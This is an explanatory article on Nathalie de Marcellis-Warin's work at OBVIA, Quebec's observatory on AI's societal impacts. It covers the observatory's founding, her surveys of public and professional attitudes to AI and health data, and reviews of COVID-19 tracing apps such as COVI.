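# Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin's role in OBVIA, Quebec's observatory on the societal impacts of AI

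## How OBVIA began and what she was responsible for, 2018 to 2020

Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin is a risk-management researcher and a full professor at Polytechnique Montréal, an engineering school. From 2016 to 2026 she headed CIRANO, a Montreal interuniversity research centre that studies organisations, risk and public policy. OBVIA, the International Observatory on the Societal Impacts of AI and Digital Technology, was founded in Quebec during that decade. Université Laval leads this research network, with money from the Fonds de recherche du Québec (FRQ), the province's public research funder. In OBVIA's first years, de Marcellis-Warin shared responsibility for its monitoring and surveys while running CIRANO. Some of the same people worked for both organisations, which makes them easy to confuse.

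She holds a master's degree in applied mathematics from Aix-Marseille University and a doctorate in management science from the École normale supérieure de Cachan, where she specialised in risk and insurance. She joined CIRANO in 2000 and became a vice-president there in either 2008 (CIRANO, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin will conclude this summer ten years of leadership*, 2026) or 2009 (CIRANO, *Appointment of Ms. Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin as President and Chief Executive Officer*, 2016). She became CIRANO's president and chief executive on 29 August 2016. On 1 September 2026 she became head of IVADO, a Montreal institute for data science and AI, as CIRANO (2026) had announced in June.

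CIRANO (2018) reported in September 2018 that it had nearly 250 researchers, in fields from economics and law to engineering and medicine, and that its mission was to speed the transfer of knowledge between research and practice. Since 2011 de Marcellis-Warin has led its Barometer, a survey of about 1,000 Quebecers on 47 public issues, including the environment, health, security and new technology. The Barometer measures risk perception, meaning how likely and how serious people think a danger is, which can differ a good deal from the danger's measured size. It also examines social acceptability, meaning how willing a population is to accept a project or technology, and looks for what drives that willingness and what conditions people attach to it. The aim is to help officials take the public's worries into account when they design policies. CIRANO calls the survey annual, but *Baromètre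 CIRANO 2018 Étude de cas sur l'intelligence artificielle* (de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 2018) lists no survey dates in 2014 or 2017.

She had also worked on AI ethics before OBVIA existed. The Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence is a set of ten ethical principles that grew out of a public consultation run from the Université de Montréal. The university opened the process at a forum in November 2017, and the final text was released on 4 December 2018. De Marcellis-Warin sat on the steering committee with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Lyse Langlois, OBVIA's future director, according to CIRANO's *Official Launching of the Montreal Declaration for a Responsible Development* (2018). Her name is also one of 18 in the credits of the Declaration itself, Université de Montréal's *Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial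 Intelligence* (2018). The Declaration's website, in Université de Montréal's *About the Montréal Declaration on Responsible AI*, has a shorter list of the scientific team that omits her, but the credits in the published text are the better authority.

### From a workshop to an observatory

The FRQ had helped to organise the November 2017 forum. According to Quebec's chief scientist, who directs the FRQ, it then proposed an observatory to bring the province's researchers together around responsible AI (Scientifique en chef du Québec, 2018). On 27 March 2018 it held a workshop on the idea at the Palais des congrès in Montreal. Nearly a hundred people came from all of Quebec's universities, along with representatives of ministries, civil society and the AI sector. Two days later, the FRQ reported in *Le Québec jette les bases d'un observatoire mondial sur les impacts sociétaux* (Fonds de recherche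 du Québec, 2018) that they had discussed what the observatory should do, who should govern and fund it, and which issues it should take up first. Neither account lists the participants.

The FRQ and Quebec's economy ministry issued a call for proposals on 4 May. Rémi Quirion, the chief scientist, summarised it for a congress in Liège at the end of the month. In *Les impacts de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018), he listed the activities as monitoring, research, governance, training and spreading knowledge, partly to support public decisions and partly to keep up a dialogue with citizens.

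Quirion announced on 3 December 2018, at a forum in Montreal on facing up to AI, that Université Laval's bid had won 7.5 million Canadian dollars over five years from the FRQ. Langlois, a professor of industrial relations who already headed Laval's Institute of Applied Ethics, took charge. Université Laval's *L'Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'intelligence artificielle et du numérique* (2018) listed close to 160 researchers. Polytechnique Montréal was among the partner institutions. According to Université Laval's *Phare de réflexion sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2018), Laval would run the observatory for five years and the partners would then take turns. But the FRQ renewed the mandate in 2023 and Laval still leads, according to Obvia's *Our mission*.

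At the launch the network went by the acronym OIISIAN. The later name comes from the French verb *obvier*, to ward off a harm.

Sources also differ on when OBVIA began. Those that give 2018 mean the announcement. OBVIA itself now gives 2019, which matches the start of its work. Langlois's undated slides presenting the new body, OISIAN's *Observatoire sur les impacts sociaux de l'IA et du numérique*, date the start of work to that summer. OBVIA opened its first competitions for scholarships and research projects on 28 June 2019, and an interim committee adopted its internal rules in November. OBVIA's *Rapport annuel 2019-2020* (2020) gives three different dates. It lists the launch under 3 December 2018, a Laval vice-rector writes in it that the university welcomed the observatory in winter 2018, and a passage about newsletters puts its creation in May 2018, the month of the call, before a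 host had been chosen.

An older biography from the institute IVADO, *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, names her as co-founder of an "International Observatory" on the "Socio-economic Impacts of Digital Transformation and AI". "International Observatory" fits OBVIA, but the rest is close to the title of a CIRANO research group on the socio-economic impacts of digital transformation, which she also headed. IVADO most likely meant OBVIA and combined the two names.

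Some evidence suggests that she personally helped create OBVIA. Three days after the launch, CIRANO (2018) wrote that she had been "very involved throughout the process", without explaining what she had done. IVADO's current biography, also titled *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin*, credits her with contributing to OBVIA's creation but drops the word "co-founder". CIRANO's biography calls her a co-founder of a francophone network on scientific advice, but for OBVIA it lists only a post. All of this evidence comes from CIRANO, which she ran at the time of the launch, and IVADO, which she runs now.

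OBVIA's own documents do not confirm the label. Its website credits the FRQ's initiative and names no individual founder. Another partner, b-com, attributed the founding in *Observatory on the social impacts of AI and digital technology* to 18 universities and colleges. It seems safe to say that she contributed to OBVIA's creation, but hard to claim more. Her part in running OBVIA is much better documented.

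### The monitoring and surveys function

OBVIA's first structure had eight research axes: health; work and employment; education; the environment and cities; arts and media; law and cybersecurity; ethics and governance; and international relations and human rights, which was due to start only in 2020. Four functions served the whole network: research and creation, which awarded scholarships and project grants; deliberation, which organised public debate; public policy, which advised governments; and monitoring and surveys (*veille et enquêtes*).

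De Marcellis-Warin led no axis. Even the one on work and employment, the nearest to her survey research on AI, had Christian Lévesque of HEC Montréal, the city's French-language business school, at its head. Her post was co-lead of monitoring and surveys, with Benoît Dostie, an economist at HEC Montréal. OBVIA's annual report for 2019–2020 shows both of them in the role but gives no starting date. (In 2023 she took on a wider OBVIA post, as scientific co-director for measurement tools, monitoring and surveys.)

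Dostie was also a CIRANO researcher, so both leaders of the function were from CIRANO. CIRANO lists the function among its projects, with its research professional Christophe Mondin on the team. A study from this group could therefore carry OBVIA's name, CIRANO's or both, and the only way to be sure is to check each one.

Surveys may have been added to the plan late. Quirion's summary of the call includes monitoring but not surveys, while Langlois's slides combine the two into one function. No document records who proposed combining them. De Marcellis-Warin is an obvious candidate because she had seven years' experience with the Barometer, but this is a guess.

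Like every co-lead of an axis or function, de Marcellis-Warin had a seat on the scientific committee. The committee had 24 members and set OBVIA's scientific strategy together with Langlois's office. Over the year it also admitted more than fifty new researchers. Langlois chaired it jointly with the two heads of research and creation. Five members, including de Marcellis-Warin and Langlois, had been on the team that wrote the Montreal Declaration, which OBVIA adopted as its ethical charter. De Marcellis-Warin did not sit on the separate steering committee, where delegates of the universities, colleges and associated organisations met.

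For its monitoring work, the function kept a running inventory of responsible AI initiatives in Canada and abroad, to identify which bodies were studying AI's effects on society, its ethics and its governance, and what form those bodies took. The public policy function was separately surveying national AI strategies at the same time.

The function had also started looking for datasets that researchers could use to analyse the effects of AI and digital technology. It began with Statistics Canada, the federal statistics agency, and its provincial counterpart, the Institut de la statistique du Québec. The annual report does not list the results of this search.

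The team's third piece of work was a map of expertise within OBVIA. They grouped researchers by training, research themes and detailed interests to see where people already collaborated across disciplines and where there was room for more. OBVIA had more than 200 researchers by 2020, a quarter of them new that year, so members probably could not have known one another's work without such a guide.

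As part of its survey work, the function carried out an exploratory study for the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, which brings together the province's professional orders, the bodies that regulate professions such as engineering and nursing. The council commissioned and paid for the study, which examined how digital technology and AI were changing the orders and their members' work. The function worked on it with the axes on work and on ethics, and the results appeared in 2021. Marc Beaudoin, the council's director general, was also on OBVIA's steering committee at the time.

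The last task was to connect OBVIA with the CIRANO Barometer, a survey that had included several questions on AI since 2018. In 2020 OBVIA described this work as in progress and said it was meant to strengthen the "synergy" between its own research and the survey. The wording suggests that the Barometer remained CIRANO's and that OBVIA hoped to draw on it. A joint survey on health data followed only in 2022.

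### What Quebecers thought of AI in April 2018

De Marcellis-Warin brought experience of surveying the public about AI to the post. CIRANO put the Barometer's first questions on AI to 1,013 people online between 5 and 10 April 2018. This was after the FRQ's workshop and before its call for proposals, so the survey was CIRANO's alone. She wrote it up with Ingrid Peignier, a project director at the centre. They weighted the answers by age, sex, region, education, mother tongue and the presence of children at home, to match Quebec's adult population.

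People expected AI to change other people's work more than their own. CIRANO's *Intelligence artificielle* (2018) reports that 61% thought AI would alter the tasks of many workers, but only 26% expected it to alter theirs. Similarly, 53% foresaw job losses for many workers in Quebec, while 17% feared for their own job. These answers need not conflict, because many workers can lose their jobs while most keep them.

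About 35% of respondents were worried about the development of AI and robots, both for themselves and for Quebec as a whole, and 45% were interested in the subject. De Marcellis-Warin concluded that Quebecers were more curious than worried. The totals support this, but worry was significantly more common among people whose education had ended at secondary school and in households with incomes under $40,000. CIRANO was less careful when it stated in its press release that a majority believed AI would make companies perform better, on the grounds that only 17% disagreed. In the slides by de Marcellis-Warin and Peignier, 42% agreed and another 34% agreed "moderately", so there is a majority only if the "moderately" answers are included.

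The definition of AI that respondents read is a bigger problem. It described a program or robot able to think for itself beyond its initial programming, but its examples were self-driving vehicles, robots that help doctors decide, smart watches and heating controlled from a phone. Phone-controlled heating does not fit that definition. Some respondents may have had a humanoid robot in mind and others a gadget they already owned, and there is no way to separate them in the results.

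The findings on training had the most bearing on policy. According to the press release, 61% of respondents were willing to take a course to adapt to the new technology; the slides give 60%, with 16% unsure. Willingness rose with education, reaching 71% among people with a postgraduate degree. It was 55% among manual and skilled trade workers, 27% of whom feared losing their own job, compared with 11% of university graduates. The people who felt most exposed were thus among the less willing to retrain, which is a difficulty for de Marcellis-Warin's recommendation of a considerable effort in training.

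When asked what governments should do first, 54% of respondents chose support for employees who might lose their jobs to new technology. Peignier found that this share did not vary with income, region, occupation, education or language. Protecting the personal data that AI programs and connected devices collect came next, at 47%, and 34% wanted public money to help companies train their staff.

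## Advice on pandemic apps, insurance, finance and competition, 2020 to 2022

In March 2020 the FRQ gave OBVIA a special grant to study the AI systems and digital tools that governments were using against COVID-19. OBVIA set up a special committee, which started several projects on how these tools affected societies. Langlois wrote at the time that the committee was meeting tirelessly to inform public decision-makers. The OBVIA annual report that describes the committee does not list its members, so it is unclear whether de Marcellis-Warin sat on it. But her monitoring and surveys function did part of the FRQ-funded work and produced a worldwide review of pandemic technologies in October 2020.

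### A review of 140 technologies

In *Recension des solutions technologiques développées dans le monde*, Mondin and de Marcellis-Warin (2020) catalogued more than 140 technologies in over 50 countries between March and June 2020. In the autumn they added the latest tools from Canada's provinces. They drew on existing lists, such as *MIT Technology Review*'s tracker of tracing apps, then searched for technologies missing from them. Six other researchers and staff contributed, including Langlois and specialists in law, physics and computer science.

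The credits list the review under OBVIA's monitoring and surveys function. Polytechnique's catalogue lists all eight people, Mondin and colleagues, as authors and CIRANO as the research centre. The credits are the better guide. The review was an OBVIA report funded by the FRQ, and its two main authors also worked at CIRANO.

The technologies included many tools besides tracing apps. The French phone operator Orange shared aggregated location data with Inserm, the national medical research institute, to show how people moved after lockdown announcements. Polish authorities could ask people in quarantine for a geolocated photo at any moment to check that they were at home. Pilot projects in France used cameras to measure the distance between passers-by. Other tools gave people a colour code for their risk of infection and used it to control who entered stations, shops or workplaces.

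The rest of the review concentrates on tracing apps. In ordinary contact tracing, health workers ask an infected person to recall everyone they were close to over the previous 14 days, and then warn those people. Tracing apps speed this up by having phones record the encounters. Mondin and de Marcellis-Warin classified the apps under four headings:

- **Purpose:** what the app is for, divided into primary, secondary and tertiary objectives.
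- **Data:** whether the app records places, usually by GPS, or encounters with other phones, usually by Bluetooth, and whether anyone could trace the data back to a person.
- **Protocol:** the rules by which phones and servers exchange data. In a centralised system a server works out who is at risk, while in a decentralised one each phone does so for its owner.
- **Legitimacy and legal framework:** the legal basis for using the app and the rules that limit it.

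The typology was meant to show what was at stake in choosing one app over another. The two authors also observed that privacy, effectiveness, social acceptability and the public's willingness to take part strongly influenced whether a technology was deployed. Some projects were delayed and others ended early, as in Norway.

### A method for choosing a technology

De Marcellis-Warin also sat on the seven-member steering committee for *Gouverner la technologie en temps de crise*, a guide for people who had to make that choice. The Human Technology Foundation, a non-profit with offices in Paris and Montreal, ran the study at the request of its partners. According to CIRANO's *Nathalie de Marcellis-Warin participates in an international multidisciplinary committee* (2020), she was already taking part by 4 May 2020, and the group had published a preliminary version.

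Catalogues list different authors for the guide. Polytechnique Montréal's *Directory of Experts* lists de Marcellis-Warin and the two heads of OBVIA's ethics axis, Allison Marchildon and Bryn Williams-Jones. The University of Namur's entry for the English edition, Poullet (2020), *Technology Governance in a time of crisis*, lists only Poullet, one of its own professors. Both entries omit most of the contributors. ITechLaw, the association of technology lawyers whose members did much of the assessment, counts 45 contributors from 13 countries on its page *Technology Governance in a Time of Crisis*. The foreword acknowledges OBVIA's researchers as collaborators, so the guide is most fairly described as a Human Technology Foundation report to which OBVIA contributed.

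The method has five steps. A government or company first sets up a governing body that includes everyone with a stake in the project, along with technical, legal and ethical experts. The members agree on a common way of looking at the crisis, work out what they need, and study the available technologies. Finally they fill in an assessment matrix, which they revise as the situation changes.

In the second step, Poullet and the other contributors argued that people judge a new technology by comparing it with things they already know, such as war, past epidemics or mass surveillance. They preferred to think in terms of care, because in a pandemic everyone is both a danger and a help to others. Opponents of tracing apps warned that emergency powers tend to become permanent, and pointed to anti-terrorism measures that had passed into ordinary law. The contributors acknowledged this precedent but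 thought the opponents might be underestimating democratic safeguards.

They were more cautious about the technology. GPS is unreliable inside large buildings. Bluetooth works indoors, but it gauges distance poorly and its signal passes through windows, so an app may record a contact between two people who were never in the same room. A centralised system gives health authorities more information for managing an epidemic, but whoever runs the server could work out who had met whom, and a single breach could expose every user. Decentralised systems reduce that danger but are harder to secure against users who send false data. Most real systems combine the two approaches.

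The contributors also warned that developers often called data anonymous when it was only pseudonymous, meaning that a code had replaced the person's name but someone could still identify the person.

The contributors considered their participatory approach incompatible with making tracing apps mandatory. Yet in their conclusion they advised that, where a voluntary app could not be useful enough, governments should either temporarily change the conditions of its use or switch to another technology. The first option seems to allow compulsion, which is hard to reconcile with their approach. Compulsion also did not guarantee wide use. An Oxford team had estimated that about 60% of a population would need to use a tracing app for it to work. India had made its app, Aarogya Setu, mandatory in some settings, but its 114 million users were still under 9% of the population.

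### The method applied to the COVI app

ITechLaw members and other contributors tried the matrix on eleven technologies, using mainly public documents. One was COVI, an app designed by a consortium under Mila, a Montreal AI research institute. COVI would estimate how likely each user was to have been exposed to COVID-19, whereas most tracing apps told users only whether they had been near someone who had it. It would combine the user's answers about age, health and behaviour with any official test result and the risk levels of other users they had met. Phones would send each other these risk levels in coded messages, with a random delay of up to a day so that recipients could not easily guess whom a warning concerned. The app would show users advice rather than a score.

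The review's four headings can be applied to COVI. Its purposes were to warn users and to give governments aggregated information about contagion. It would collect GPS, Bluetooth and health data. Its protocol was mostly decentralised, but a central server would hold pseudonymised data for training the AI model. Its legal basis was consent, under Canadian federal and provincial privacy law.

The matrix has seven criteria. For each one, the governing body describes the technology, lists the risks and looks for ways to reduce them. The assessment of COVI, dated 1 June 2020, and the remarks on it elsewhere in the guide come to the following:

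| Criterion | In COVI's favour | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical purpose and societal benefit | Use would be voluntary, and advice would cause less panic than a raw score | Tracing needed about 60% uptake, though Mila thought 10% enough for the AI features |
| Accountability | A non-profit trust would manage the data, with outside reviews | Non-profit status does not rule out private interests |
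| Transparency and explainability | Mila would quiz a sample of users to check that they understood the terms | Users would not learn how the app had calculated their risk |
| Fairness and non-discrimination | Vulnerable groups would have a voice in the trust, and outsiders would test for bias | Marginalised people were the most exposed to the virus and the least able to use the app |
| Safety and reliability | Health authorities would confirm positive tests with a one-time code | Users could enter false symptoms, and the public might trust the app too much |
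| Open data, fair competition and intellectual property | Mila planned to release the code as open source | Mila had not yet chosen a licence |
| Privacy | Phones would delete data within 30 days, and the trust would delete training data within 90 | The temporary GPS version had a security weakness |

The assessors' main recommendation was a public education programme. They also wanted users to know that COVI was not a medical device and could not replace medical advice. The guide's assessment describes COVI as designed to work with systems in other countries, but a comparison table in the same guide marks it as unable to work across borders.

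The assessment was favourable, but it covered only a plan. COVI had not been launched, Mila was still setting up the trust, and the assessors relied heavily on Mila's own white paper. Two of the three assessors, Marchildon and the mathematician Manuel Morales, also had ties to Mila as members of OBVIA, which had launched a civic forum on AI with Mila and others in November 2019. Mila had also agreed to let OBVIA researchers evaluate the app. None of this shows that the assessors were lenient, but a government would have needed a test of the working app before relying on their conclusions.

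More broadly, Poullet and the other contributors also recommended that an independent body oversee each technology and that providers publish impact assessments. They said governments should pass laws against discrimination and misuse of data, and withdraw the tools once they were no longer needed. Employers, who might be tempted to use pandemic tools to monitor working hours and breaks, should keep the data in separate databases and not process employees' health data themselves.

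The contributors hoped that their method would be used for other digital health services after the pandemic. In *Les applications de traçage des contacts*, a November 2022 report for a Council of Europe committee, Baker (2022) still described the ethical and legal frameworks for health, lifestyle and well-being apps as unclear.

In 2022, de Marcellis-Warin returned to the public's view of tracing apps as one of eleven authors, led by Osmanlliu, of a study in the *Journal of Personalized Medicine*. It covered exposure notification apps, which warn people that they have been near an infected person. Patients and citizens helped design the study, much as the guide had urged developers to involve the public early. Polytechnique Montréal's listing of the article does not connect it with OBVIA.

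### Insurance, finance and cartels

The Human Technology Foundation and its OPTIC network also coordinated a report on AI in insurance, de Marcellis-Warin's doctoral field. She wrote *Intelligence artificielle, solidarité et assurances en Europe et au Canada* (2020) with Langlois, Marc-Antoine Dilhac (who co-led OBVIA's deliberation function) and two others. OBVIA listed it among its work with partners and described it as a set of guiding principles and good practices for the insurance industry. Canadian and French partners took part, and the subtitle calls the report a road map for international cooperation.

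In 2021 she and Dilhac wrote *L'intelligence artificielle en finance* with four others, a report recommending ways to use AI responsibly in the industry. Two of the four, Morales and Rheia Khalaf, had worked on the pandemic guide. Polytechnique Montréal's entry for the report mentions neither OBVIA nor a client, and the shared authors are not enough to show that it was an OBVIA report.

Her articles on competition were academic work with other co-authors. In 2021, she published "Vers un virage algorithmique de la lutte anticartels ?" with Frédéric Marty and Thierry Warin in the journal *Éthique publique*. The article is about whether the fight against cartels, groups of competing firms that agree to fix prices or divide up a market, is turning to algorithms. That year the three also wrote with Thelisson about AI that manipulates how markets behave, and about advance assessment as one of the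 regulator's tools. Their 2022 article on the manipulation of consumers covers two kinds of response, algorithms that work on the consumer's behalf and tools with which firms regulate themselves. De Marcellis-Warin, Marty and Warin wrote about the regulation of AI more generally in 2025, in an article on risk-based rules.

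## Surveys of professionals and of the public on health data, 2020 to 2022

While OBVIA was studying pandemic apps, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin were also surveying Quebec's regulated professions. Their client, the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec, had signed the Montreal Declaration and joined OBVIA by December 2019, according to its *Intelligence artificielle : le Conseil interprofessionnel multiplie ses démarches* (2019). The council wanted to know what professionals thought of digital technology, and of AI in particular, what difficulties they had adopting it, and what they expected from their professional orders.

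According to *Les pratiques numériques des professionnels au Québec* (de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin, 2021), OBVIA's monitoring and surveys function directed the study in collaboration with CIRANO. CIRANO also hosted the questionnaire on its servers. OBVIA had planned to involve its axes on work and on ethics, but neither appears in the credits. The credits do list a committee of experts who checked the questions, including Langlois, Dostie and researchers from OBVIA's public policy and health groups.

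### How the professionals were chosen

Quebec had 46 professional orders in March 2020, covering 55 professions and 407,773 members. With the council, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin picked eleven professions for close study. They wanted professions from each of three sectors (law and business, engineering and science, health and human relations), some ahead in their use of technology and some behind. Between October 2020 and January 2021 they held six group discussions and more than ten interviews, all by video or telephone, with over 50 people. Ordinary members and representatives of the orders met in separate groups.

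An online questionnaire was open to members of all 46 orders from November 2020 to mid-February 2021. The orders passed on the invitation through newsletters, intranets or mailing lists. In total, 3,052 people completed the questionnaire, or 0.75% of all members. The target had been 8%, or about 32,600 people.

De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin acknowledged that the sample was not representative. They weighted the overall results using official figures on the orders' membership and its distribution by region. Such weighting helps if too many engineers reply, for example, but not if those who reply are keener on technology than those who don't, which could easily happen with an online questionnaire about digital technology. Their executive summary applies the percentages to "Quebec professionals", but it is safer to read them as describing the people who answered.

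### What professionals thought of AI

Of the respondents, 12% said that their organisation used AI tools to help make decisions, 60% said it did not, and 28% did not know. In health and human relations, 33% did not know, compared with 22% in each of the other two sectors. The 60% figure may be too high, because participants in the discussions often found the vocabulary of AI confusing, and people can use software without knowing that it contains AI.

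The questionnaire also had four statements about AI's effects:

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI will make organisations perform better | 68% | 12% | 19% |
| AI will make my own practice perform better | 56% | 23% | 21% |
| AI will transform my practice | 59% | 12% | 30% |
| I am ready to delegate some of my tasks to a robot or AI system | 38% | 41% | 21% |

As in the 2018 Barometer, people expected AI to affect others more than themselves, though the gap was smaller here and concerned benefits.

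The discussions help explain the split over delegation. Participants were happy for software to sort thousands of documents, or for a clinician to follow a standard questionnaire during an examination. But they insisted that any opinion or decision remain the professional's, because the professional is liable for it and the law reserves certain acts for members of a professional order. Someone who used AI every day could therefore still refuse to "delegate" to it. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin also thought that many respondents had never come across such a system and were being careful.

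Most of the tools participants described were modest. Health professionals had questionnaires that recommended a treatment, and pointed out that patients could choose their answers to get the treatment they wanted. Human resources advisers were starting to use software that sorted job applications, and knew that a program trained on past hiring could reinforce the biases it was supposed to remove. Accountants estimated that at most a quarter of their tasks had any automated component.

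Participants expected more advanced AI to stay within research projects for a long time because of its cost and the ethical problems it raised. But general-purpose chatbots reached the public less than two years later.

### Perceived risks and what the orders should do

In the survey, 38% of respondents feared losing their professional independence to technology suppliers. Participants in the discussions described suppliers who bundled equipment with maintenance and services, and whose systems were incompatible with those of other suppliers, which made it hard for customers to switch. Many professionals did not know enough to compare products and were afraid of making an expensive mistake.

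The headline of the Conseil interprofessionnel du Québec's *Un professionnel sur deux a des craintes concernant son indépendance professionnelle* (2021) reported this finding as one in two, although the share of all respondents was 38%. The council may have left out people with no opinion, which would bring the figure closer to half. The executive summary similarly overstates a result, reporting that 81% thought digital technology would transform their profession when they had agreed only that it would directly change certain tasks.

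About half of respondents (52%) rated their command of digital tools at four or five out of five. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin warned that people tend to overrate themselves on such questions. Participants in the discussions admitted that their knowledge was limited on more technical questions. The two researchers also concluded that professionals seemed poorly informed about cybersecurity, even though they have a duty to protect the public.

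The recommendations took the form of a list of what professionals expected from their orders:

- training in digital basics and ethics from the start of a professional's education, much like existing courses on workplace health and safety, and continuing afterwards;
- guides that are easy to find and regularly updated;
- a service to assess a professional's needs and advise on purchases;
- some form of validation or certification for the tools they use;
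- joint projects with technology developers.

Professionals also wanted their orders to act before problems arose. On AI, de Marcellis-Warin and Mondin saw a need to define the terms precisely and perhaps to set clear limits, profession by profession, on using AI for reserved acts. The advice on purchases and certification directly addresses the fear of suppliers, but the orders would have to build or bring in the expertise it requires.

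The council presented the findings in April 2021 at an online conference on AI and the regulation of professions, with nearly 200 participants. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin also contributed to another OBVIA report on regulated professions, by Corbett and Tchatchouang Wanko.

### The health data barometer

The second survey was of the general public. On 17 and 18 November 2022, OBVIA held a symposium in Montreal on digital health data, whose themes were trust and health as a common good. De Marcellis-Warin and Mondin presented the results of a new barometer there, with help from Thomas Gleize, a research professional at CIRANO, according to CIRANO's *International symposium* (2022). The barometer carries the names of both OBVIA and CIRANO, but all three people worked at CIRANO, and it is hard to tell what OBVIA contributed apart from the symposium.

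*De Marcellis-Warin, Nathalie*, Polytechnique Montréal's list of her publications, classifies the barometer as a conference presentation. CIRANO (2022) published a page of highlights. The survey had 1,005 respondents and covered their digital habits, views on sharing data and perceptions of AI in health. The analysis combined descriptive statistics with significance tests on socio-demographic variables. These tests check whether differences between groups, such as younger and older people, are larger than chance alone would usually produce. The highlights give no results by group.

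They give no figure on AI either, although AI is in the presentation's title. The closest finding is about health apps: ease of use seemed to matter more to people than effectiveness, security or privacy. CIRANO's main figures are these:

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sharing personal data | 53% said they did so "never" or "very rarely" |
| Social media | 83% had a personal profile, and 80% of those could be identified from it |
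| Benefits of using health data | 9 in 10 saw very strong benefits for problems in health services |
| Public disclosure of health data | 53% thought it "possible" or "certain", mainly through a security breach |
| Trust to manage data issues | 75% trusted health professionals, 59% university researchers and 18% the big technology firms |

CIRANO concluded that Quebecers saw health data as a common good, valuable but in need of protection. The answers on benefits and risks fit this reading. But the 53% is hard to interpret because it combines "certain" with "possible", which is a weak answer about risk since almost anything is possible.

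### How inconsistent are people about sharing?

CIRANO also found that people's stated caution about sharing data seemed inconsistent with their digital habits. It cited 53% who say they rarely or never share personal data and 83% who have a social media profile. These figures add up to 136%, so by these figures at least 36% of respondents must belong to both groups, and as many as 53% could.

A stricter count includes only people whose profile identifies them, for example by a photo or full name. They make up 80% of 83%, or about 66% of respondents. Since 53% said they rarely or never shared personal data, at least about 19% of respondents (53 + 66 − 100) said this while having a profile that identified them.

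Even these people may not be contradicting themselves. Someone may have opened an account ten years ago and posted little since, or may not think of a name and photo as "personal data". Someone can also reasonably be relaxed about holiday pictures but strict about medical records. The figures show that many people are less careful with their data than they say they are, but are poor evidence of how people would treat their health data.

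### Does a three-point margin of error apply?

For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of people giving an answer and n is the number of respondents. The margin is widest when p is one half, where it is 3.1 percentage points for 1,005 respondents.

If that margin applied, the 53% who thought a disclosure possible or certain could represent between 49.9% and 56.1% of the population, which is barely enough evidence to call them a majority. The differences in trust are much too large for that margin to explain. Results for subgroups would be less precise, with a margin of about 7 points for a group of 200 people.

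The formula for the three-point margin of error assumes that every adult had a known chance of selection. CIRANO described the sample as representative of Quebec's population but didn't explain how it recruited people. A sample can match the population's age, sex and region and still consist of volunteers from an online panel, who may be more comfortable with technology than other people. Without knowing the recruitment method, readers can't tell whether the margin of error and the significance tests are valid.

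### A larger survey two years earlier

Researchers at the École nationale d'administration publique (ENAP), Quebec's school of public administration, had already studied the subject in autumn 2020. For *Enquête sur l’acceptabilité sociale du partage des renseignements de santé*, Caron, Montmarquette and colleagues (2020) surveyed 2,016 adults, half by telephone and half online. The polling firm SOM generated the telephone numbers at random and drew most of the online respondents from its own randomly recruited panel. It used an outside panel to find more people aged 18 to 34.

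The team reported a maximum margin of error of 2.4 points. This margin has a firmer basis than any margin for the barometer, though only 19% of the people reached by telephone and 15% of those invited online took part. The survey was not fully independent of CIRANO, because Claude Montmarquette was an economist there.

Caron and colleagues asked about consent, whereas the barometer's published results are mostly about habits and trust. About 60% of respondents favoured sharing health information in general, and more than 80% were open to sharing their own if they could attach conditions. Few accepted sharing without conditions, and few refused it altogether. Willingness depended heavily on who would receive the information, which is consistent with the barometer's wide gap between health professionals and technology firms.

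In a second round of questions, the interviewers returned to everyone who had been undecided or opposed, or had expressed reservations, about at least one type of recipient. They asked whether these people would agree to share their data if it brought certain benefits, such as lower costs, faster diagnosis or more lives saved. Caron and colleagues reported that 91.7% changed their minds (the counts in their chart give 91.1%). Most of the rest said they might reconsider under conditions such as anonymity and security. The team concluded that nearly 98% of those who had been reluctant might agree to share. They recommended better public communication and regular ways of holding the system to account.

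This evidence is weaker than it looks, because respondents were asked to suppose that sharing would save lives, which doesn't test whether they would believe it if told. No comparison group heard the question a second time without the benefits, so some of the change may come from the repetition or from a wish to be agreeable. In *Mériter et renforcer la confiance des citoyens* (2022), Quebec's advisory body on the ethics of science, the Commission de l’éthique en science et en technologie, describes the benefits as still often hypothetical.

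The second round also covered only the first type of recipient a person had objected to, in an order that began with the health network and ended with private companies. For 1,119 of the 1,873 people concerned, that was the health network. Someone with doubts about both hospitals and companies was therefore asked again only about hospitals, so the 98% figure cannot be taken as consent to sharing with business.

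### Would education make people more willing?

CIRANO concluded from the barometer that digital health tools could improve access to care, but that governments would have to accompany them with public education and better supervision. There is some support for the need for public education. In the ENAP survey, three quarters of respondents believed that health professionals had to enter their diagnoses in a patient's electronic record, which the researchers treated as a sign of confusion about how the system works. People in France also want more information about the uses of health data, according to the Plateforme des données de santé's *Baromètre citoyen de connaissance Données de santé* (2026).

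People who want information may be reluctant for reasons other than a lack of it. Peretti-Watel and Didier, working from French data, have warned against treating reluctance as ignorance, and the Quebec results give some support to that warning. Most respondents who trusted their doctors did not trust technology firms, and a general lack of knowledge about data would not explain that difference. People may be judging what each recipient is likely to do with their records.

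The research institute IRIS has criticised opening health data to industry. Its objection concerns who should benefit from the data, so a person can share it while fully understanding how the data would be stored and protected. Limits on commercial use might address the objection, but a public information campaign would not. CIRANO's call for better supervision is compatible with such limits, though the highlights do not specify any.

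### Who has used the barometer

The clearest use of the barometer is in *Hub d’innovation IA-Santé*, a road map for a Montreal centre on AI and health from Montréal InVivo, the city's life sciences cluster. It cites the barometer alongside the ENAP survey and research at the Université de Sherbrooke. The plan's supporters wanted easier access to health data and a "social pact" with the public on how the data are used. They listed the public's fear of sharing data among the difficulties to overcome, which is close to the attitude that Peretti-Watel and Didier warned against. But they also reported that support drops sharply when data are not anonymous, include genetic information or go to private companies for commercial purposes.

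Montréal InVivo called the barometer's November 2022 results "intermediate", which suggests it expected more to follow. Researchers who study transparency in the reuse of health data have also cited the 2022 presentation of the barometer.

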